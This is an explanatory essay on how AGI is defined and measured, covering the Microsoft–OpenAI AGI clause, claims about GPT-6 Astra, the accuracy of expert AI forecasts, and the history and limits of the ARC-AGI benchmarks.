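OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years their partnership included a condition about AGI. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The condition was meant to stop one company from owning something that was supposed to benefit everyone.

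Huxiu says the contract did not make clear what would count as AGI. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial trigger, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

OpenAI's board also had a conflict of interest, because declaring AGI would have freed its own company from obligations at Microsoft's expense. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. But its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever was earlier. OpenAI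 would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the procedure had not changed. On 27 April, they changed the contract again. According to Huxiu, Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. The panel apparently never had to rule on anything.

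### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at a news conference on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said people might look back in a few years and decide AGI was created around this time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model." According to Huxiu, he also welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

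His colleagues gave different answers around the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. The three may agree about what Astra can do and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived and congratulated OpenAI. In the same post he mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra and another 400,000 processors about to come into use. He has an obvious interest in the claim, which doesn't make it false, but he didn't define AGI in a way that anyone could check.

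Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* includes replies from several researchers. The table compares their standards with those of Brockman, Huang and the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Who | Standard for AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | None given; OpenAI's charter requires better performance than people at most valuable work | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Jensen Huang | None given | Nobody can check |
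| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Open-ended ability, which he thinks came with language | Yes, but so did much older models |
| Ben Goertzel | Generality that includes a creative spark | No, in his view |
| Joscha Bach, AI researcher | Better learning and reasoning than people, from much less reading | No |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | The foundation does not claim so |

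OpenAI's own charter is the obvious standard for Brockman's claim. Todd thinks meeting it would require an AI that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job, and in April, before Astra, he wrote that this had clearly not happened. One of the gaps he listed was work lasting more than a couple of days. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to Astra, says it can work on a single project for several days, so that gap has narrowed, at least for some projects.

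The workplace benchmarks are less impressive. Live Science reports OpenAI's figure of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, which tests whether AI agents can complete business tasks involving several applications. On a test of work in 44 occupations by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't compare Astra with people doing whole jobs, so they can't settle whether it outperforms people at most paid work, but they would be surprising if it did.

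Some of the replies required more than human-level ability. Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. That is useful evidence against Astra being superhuman, but an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do would surely be an AGI. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, though he didn't propose a way to test it. Bach wants a system that is more compact than a person and learns better from less reading. People fail that test by definition, so it seems too strict if AGI means roughly human breadth.

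Agüera y Arcas, like Morris and colleagues, separates generality from the level of performance. He calls the first large language models general although they were barely articulate. This use of the words is consistent, but by that standard AGI arrived years ago, and Astra's release had no bearing on whether it had been achieved.

### Why one system can pass and fail

In people, mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably also do fairly well on a memory test, so a few tests can reveal a lot about a person's other abilities. AI systems have much more uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Whether such a system counts as general depends on how a definition combines strengths and weaknesses.

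Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much this choice matters by combining the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues in other ways. Write each of the *n* ability scores as a percentage *s*ᵢ. The *generalised mean* is

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a high score can make up for a low one. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

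Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The low scores reflect the gap in memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a high total can hide this gap. A system could score 90% overall and still have something like amnesia.

The exact figure of 24% is not very reliable. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would give a different result. The direction of the change is more reliable. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while Fourati's measure would rise much more.

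If a definition of AGI requires a system to pass every test, the system's weakest result determines whether it qualifies. The Metaculus question cannot resolve until a system meets all four criteria, even if it is superhuman at three of them. Adding tests can only delay when a system qualifies. If a system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have a 41% chance of meeting all four. Marcus's rule of three tasks out of five is less strict, since a system could fail the coffee test and still qualify.

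A machine can't meet a strict definition of AGI by excelling at only a few tasks, which is an advantage, but strictness also delays the point at which a machine counts as AGI. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2015 that a machine would probably be vastly superhuman at many jobs by the time it matched people at the last one. If AI research were among the jobs automated early, most of the important changes could happen before the machine could do everything the definition required, such as making coffee.

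## How well did researchers predict when milestones would be passed?

People who disagree about what counts as AGI can still predict when a robot will fold laundry or a program will win a mathematics competition, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check. The largest early set comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 researchers with recent papers at two leading machine-learning conferences.

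### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from transcribing speech to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, so only a few dozen people judged each task. A task counted as *feasible* if a well-funded top laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, even if no laboratory wanted to try.

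In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), about half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. For folding laundry, the median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions often produced inconsistent answers. The median respondent to the first version gave AI a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while the median answer to the second version was 27.5%.

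Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get a single date for each task. By this method, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible by mid-2026. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in this survey requires machines to beat human workers at every task, had an even chance of being achieved by 2061.

Forecasts of when a milestone will be "feasible" are hard to check, because outsiders can't observe what a company could do but hasn't tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public". That is easier to verify, but the answer depends partly on what companies want to build and disclose.

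### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, assessed all 32 tasks in early 2023. He counted a task as feasible by a given date if an AI system had publicly done it within the following year. He judged that 10 tasks had become feasible, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

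A forecaster could get the total right while being wrong about every individual task, so Levermore also calculated a *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

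The researchers scored 0.21. (Another copy of Levermore's post gives 0.19, but his table of forecasts and verdicts yields 0.21.) When Levermore shuffled the forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But AI progressed faster than they expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

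The comparison with shuffled forecasts makes the researchers look better than they were. Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average score over all possible shuffles of his table is about 0.27. A harder comparison is with someone who expected the same total of 9 tasks but knew nothing about individual tasks, and so gave each a 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22. The researchers' opinions about particular tasks therefore added almost nothing to their fairly good guess about the total.

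Levermore rounded most forecasts down. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted the forecast as 10% after five and a half years. Drawing a straight line between their answers gives nearly the same score, about 0.22, although he thought rounding down unfairly penalised the researchers. It worsened their score on tasks AI had reached and improved it on tasks AI hadn't. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans at the game *Angry Birds* within four years and a 90% chance within six. AI had not done it after five and a half years, but rounding down meant the forecast counted as only 50%.

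The small number of tasks and the subjective verdicts are more serious problems. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Another referee might well have disagreed, and changing that one verdict would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Six of the tasks in late 2026

The ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026. Adding up the median chances gives about 13 of the 32 tasks expected to be achieved by then, but nobody appears to have published a full count of how many were. The table covers six tasks. Its dates come from the averaged curves, and its percentages come only from the respondents who gave chances for fixed years.

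| Task | Even chance by | Chance by mid-2026 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Reached |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 25% | Reached |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Not publicly shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 57.5% | Not publicly shown |
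| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 27.5% | Cannot be decided |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 1% | Cannot be decided |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90, but those problems had been public for almost a year. In December the start-up Axiom tried its system on the new paper, and within days it had solved all twelve problems with proofs that a computer could check. The system took longer than the students were allowed, though the task's wording sets no time limit. AI reached this milestone about 25 years before the date by which respondents had given it a 50% chance.

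AI could write the essay by 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. Today's AI detectors might flag such an essay, but the plagiarism detectors of 2016 looked for copied passages.

Progress in robotics has been slower. In 2025 Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, but napkins are easier to fold than shirts. The same year, the company Generalist showed a robot copying small structures made of a few bricks, which is much easier than building a LEGO set. A well-funded laboratory might be able to get a robot to fold shirts or build LEGO sets within a year if it tried, so under a strict reading both milestones could be called undecided.

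The other two tasks require a song and a work of fiction "good enough" to be hits, which is hard to judge because hits also depend on fame and marketing. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song credited to the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, and the Top 40 is much harder to reach. In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers compared short passages imitating a famous author. They preferred those by a model fine-tuned on the author's books to those by other trained writers. The passages were only a few hundred words long, so the result is weak evidence about whole novels.

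If laundry and LEGO count as failures, the forecasts for the first four tasks have a Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as always answering 50%. Four tasks can't represent the whole list, and the researchers did better on some other tasks. For example, they gave AI a 65% chance of transcribing speech in noise as well as a typical person, and Levermore judged that it had done so by 2023. But the errors in the table fit the pattern he found, in which AI progressed faster than forecast in mathematics and writing and slower in robotics.

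### How the dates moved

AI Impacts, which ran the 2016 survey with academic partners, repeated it twice. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) had 738 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 in October 2023. Both surveys kept the definition of HLMI and the original 32 tasks, with minor wording changes.

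Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, they moved it to 2047. Their dates for narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 dates becoming earlier and 11 later.

That combination is a little odd if the tasks are steps towards HLMI. Respondents may have seen language models as evidence about general ability that had little to do with Atari games or LEGO. HLMI dates may also be unstable. In the 2023 survey, people who named a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such differences count against the accuracy of the forecasts. However, the two surveys weighted both versions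 of the question equally, so the wording doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift. A change in who took part probably doesn't either, since the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had similar opinions to the rest.

### Forecasting contests

Researchers know a lot about AI but may have no special skill at forecasting. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the platform Hypermind among people who forecast regularly. They predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school math contests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

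| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 52% by June 2025. A Google model nearly reached that in the first year. Steinhardt wrote that he would have predicted even slower progress. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested resistance to deliberate tricks, an area that had attracted much less investment than language models.

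The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in a larger group. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 80 experts on global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, including ones on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

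Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Researchers in 2016 were about right on the total number of tasks AI would master, but they were too optimistic about robots and games. The forecasting contests asked mostly about language and mathematics, where progress was fastest. If they had asked about physical tasks such as doing laundry, the same forecasters might have proved too optimistic.

FRI now runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts who answer new questions every few months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In 2026 FRI said that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

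The average expert on the panel expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" AI scenario matched events best. This figure is easy to misread as the probability of that scenario by 2030, which is how the panel's report originally presented it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording to match the question after criticism in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two meanings differ because an expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario.

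The panel's AGI forecast also depends on its members' future opinions. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when AGI would arrive, if it does so by then, was 2050. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and good results on next year's benchmarks would not show that it is right. FRI found that, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had little connection with their views on long-term risk.

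### Why accurate dates are not enough

A panel is perfectly *calibrated* if half of the tasks it gives a 50% chance are achieved, and likewise for every other percentage. Even if a future panel were perfectly calibrated, policymakers could not tell from its forecasts which tasks to treat as canaries.

Suppose two tasks each have a 50% chance of being feasible within five years, and AI has a 20% chance of reaching general ability in that time. The first task is equally likely to be feasible whether or not general ability is near, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the estimate for general ability at 20%. The second task has an 80% chance of being feasible if general ability is near and a 42.5% chance if it isn't. Its overall chance is also 50% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.5), but a pass raises the estimate to 32%. A survey that asks only when each task will be feasible can't distinguish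 the two. It would have to ask for the chance of a pass if general ability is near and the chance if it isn't.

Grace and colleagues did not choose their 32 tasks as canaries, so they had no particular reason to ask how forecasts would change if a given hypothesis were true. AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025 came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey helps to track a worldview in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and a range of risks. Questions chosen with a hypothesis in mind are more likely to reveal something about it, but forecasters would still need to say how their answers depend on whether it is true.

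Surprises are also hard to interpret. Survey respondents in 2016 gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years. Perhaps they thought this required something close to general intelligence, in which case the pass should greatly shorten their AGI timelines. Or perhaps they were wrong about what the competition requires, as Hofstadter was about chess, and should mainly change their minds about mathematics. Nobody asked them what a pass would mean, so we can't tell which from their forecasts.

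## What did progress on ARC-AGI show?

Unlike the researchers who ran the 2016 survey, the designers of ARC-AGI said beforehand what they would conclude if an AI passed. AI took about five years to do well on the first version of the test, about a year on the second and about six months on the third. The designers called each result real progress but not AGI. How much progress each result showed depends on how the systems got their scores.

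### Skill and intelligence

The ARC-AGI series began with a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which argued that AI researchers kept confusing intelligence with skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have programmed in chess knowledge or trained it on millions of games. Chollet says that developers with unlimited knowledge or data can "buy" any level of skill. He concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning a broad range of new skills. Chess does not meet this condition, so Simon and Hofstadter were wrong to treat it as a test of general intelligence.

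Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task that a system learns to a given standard, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and each get an hour of practice at an unfamiliar game, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent. The full formula averages over a range of tasks, which for human-like intelligence should be the tasks people can learn.

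Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and there is no general way to find that length. Chollet instead designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), to hold knowledge and experience roughly constant, and scored systems by how many puzzles they solve.

He did not claim that this was the one true definition. A test only needs efficient learning to be a sign of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) finds that hard to deny, while doubting that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

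### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This puzzle is a simplified version of one in Chollet's paper (R is a red cell, B is blue and dots are black):

```
Example 1       Example 2       Test

R . . B         R . .           B . . . R
                . . .
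                B . .

   ↓               ↓               ↓

. . R B         . . .               ?
                R . .
                B . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be "move red two cells to the right". The second example rules that out, because there red moves one cell down. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both examples. The answer is therefore `B R . . .`, although red never moves left in the examples. An answer with one wrong cell counts as a failure.

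Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and an average of 3.3 examples. They require only knowledge that Chollet thought people are born with or acquire very early, such as the persistence of objects, counting to about ten, and simple geometry.

Chollet built several defences against memorisation into ARC-AGI. Each of the 1,000 puzzles was meant to be unique, so remembering the answer to one would not solve another. Each puzzle gave only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. He made the puzzles by hand, because a solver could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He also kept 200 puzzles private, so developers could not solve them first and build the answers into their systems.

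Chollet admitted that 1,000 puzzles might still overlap enough to allow shortcuts. No one had checked whether a high score predicted success at anything else, either.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. A programmer writes a library of operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. It then runs that combination on the test grid. The program could solve the puzzle above if someone had thought to include "slide until contact" in the library.

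Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far larger GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The best open entry in that year's contest scored 53.5% with *test-time training*, which means training a model further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the costs at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, using prices that OpenAI set later. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

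OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Gary Marcus and others complained that OpenAI's announcement did not make this clear. The training broke no rule, since Chollet had published those puzzles for developers to use. But people do well on the puzzles without practice, and nobody could tell how much the training had helped o3, because ARC Prize had not tested a version without it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, so its score doesn't show how much the training had helped the earlier one.

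Brute-force search had also weakened the benchmark before o3. ARC Prize notes that simply enumerating programs could have solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries had reached 81% on the private set. o3 far outscored other general-purpose models but only slightly outscored programs built for the test.

### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules or work out what a symbol stood for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30%, and in May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%.

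A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%, at about $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It trained a fairly small model on artificial puzzles and added test-time training. Large commercial models soon scored much higher. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% in November 2025 and 85% the following February. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. These models had learned to reason at length by practising on problems with checkable answers.

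ARC puzzles have checkable answers too. The designers believe that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent a puzzle, solve it, check the solution and learn from the successful reasoning, and a company can repeat this millions of times. Chollet had chosen puzzles that he thought would be hard to mass-produce this way.

The designers' published evidence is a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning. They had given the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that it included millions of artificial puzzles, because the model could have learned the colours from the original puzzles and the many discussions of them on the public web.

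### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The third version replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use at most five keys, an undo key and a click.

The designers tested a preview in summer 2025. The best entry, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then searched widely, scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). General-purpose models first scored far lower on the full version, but their scores rose quickly. The scores in this table are for private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

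| Release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.50% and uses an easier baseline, roughly the median player among those who finished each level.

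Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, while the Standard harness keeps only the notes in the model's replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, whereas the Provider Adapter summarises them.

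OpenAI measured the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. On the public games, which are easier, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. In the second setup, it wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. Memory may explain this too. Without private reasoning, Astra perhaps did more of its thinking in the visible replies, which the harness kept.

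The 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier models. A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, a mistake TNW acknowledged making. The closest earlier result to the 99.9% is Sol's 38.3%, but that was on the easier games. For the same reason, the 38.3% doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores.

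The 99.9% seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too. Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and now publishes both scores.

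Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At its highest setting, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. The designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but they acknowledged that Astra did not.

A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary player gets. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, but Alberto writes in his newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's estimate seems more plausible, because many testers failed to finish a game and the scoring penalises even modest inefficiency. If that estimate is roughly right, Astra probably beat the average tester even with the Standard harness.

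### What the designers said before and after

| Version | Before the high scores | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | A human-level solver could learn, from a few examples, many tasks that normally need human-like intelligence (2019) | A breakthrough in handling novelty, but o3 is not AGI because it fails some very easy tasks (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Will challenge o3 and show that people can still devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI (2024) | Tracked the arrival of useful reasoning, though models had probably trained on similar puzzles (2026) |
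| ARC-AGI-3 | Rapid gains would be real progress, but saturation would not prove AGI (2026) | A step change and a major milestone, but not AGI (2026) |

Claims about what solving ARC-AGI would show changed most for the first version. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a successful solver's range would be close to that of human thought. He called this "highly speculative" and said it might prove wrong, as Newell's hopes for chess had. By December 2024 he was writing that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that the foundation had said so dozens of times that year. The foundation's warning came before o3's result, but it claimed much less for the benchmark than Chollet had suggested in 2019.

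For the third version, the designers kept to what they had said. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The limit to the benchmark matters because its games, unlike most jobs, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Do models find the intended rules?

The first two versions of ARC-AGI check only the final grid, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out. A model can produce the right grid using a rule the designer never intended. Suppose a puzzle asks for the tallest shape, but the tallest shape in every example also has the most cells. A solver that counts cells will fit all the examples and may well get the test right too.

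Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied this problem. Her paper *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described ARC as a promising benchmark. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC, which groups simple ARC-style puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside". Someone who understands a concept should solve most of the puzzles in its group. People solved 91% of the tests, while the program that had won the 2020 contest solved about half.

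Reasoning models later closed that gap in accuracy. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3 and other models and also asked them to state their rules. The best models were about as accurate as people when the grids came as text, but their rules captured the intended concept far less often. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the grids came as images, yet they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the models grasped the concepts in text and understated it in images.

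These results are limited because the rule a model states may not be the one it used, a few examples can't always single out one correct rule, and the models date from 2025. Still, the study makes it hard to infer from a high score that a model interprets the puzzles as people do. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that has found the rule in an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse it in closely related problems.

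### Real gains or engineered ones?

The series can be read as tracking a real gain in handling novelty. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 but hardly improved on ARC-AGI-1. Scores then rose suddenly with reasoning models, and over the next year similar models became very useful for programming. ARC-AGI-1 worked well as a canary for that change. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the change, though the benchmark's designers have an obvious interest in that claim.

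On the other reading, each version measured a particular gap in ability that developers could close through engineering. A system called TRM, which can't hold a conversation, supports this view. It has only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, yet scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026). That is nine times GPT-4o's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to such puzzles may measure aptitude for the puzzles. TRM shows that a narrow system can do well on ARC-AGI-1, as Deep Blue did at chess, so a high score is good evidence of general ability only if a general-purpose system gets it without special preparation.

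GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both sets of grid puzzles but only 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles had measured a broad ability to handle novelty, we would expect the model to do better on the games. OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness explains part of the shortfall. Difficulty in seeing the games may explain more of it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The designers had concluded the opposite, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-built harness and so could evidently read the screen. But that harness let the model run its own code on the game's grids, which may have made up for poor perception.

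With the same harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on another game, which suggests that the harness's builders had engineered a solution to particular games. By July 2026, outside developers had built agents that scored 99% or more on all 25 public games, according to self-reported results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The developers could study those games in advance. One agent writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far and plans its moves in the simulation. When ARC Prize gave Astra a similar workspace for running code, Astra built its own simulations and search programs for each game, doing for itself some of what developers had engineered by hand.

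Games by a different designer would provide better evidence. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set called Witness, and The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results fit training on similar games. Such training was possible because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but Witness is one person's test and can't show that it happened.

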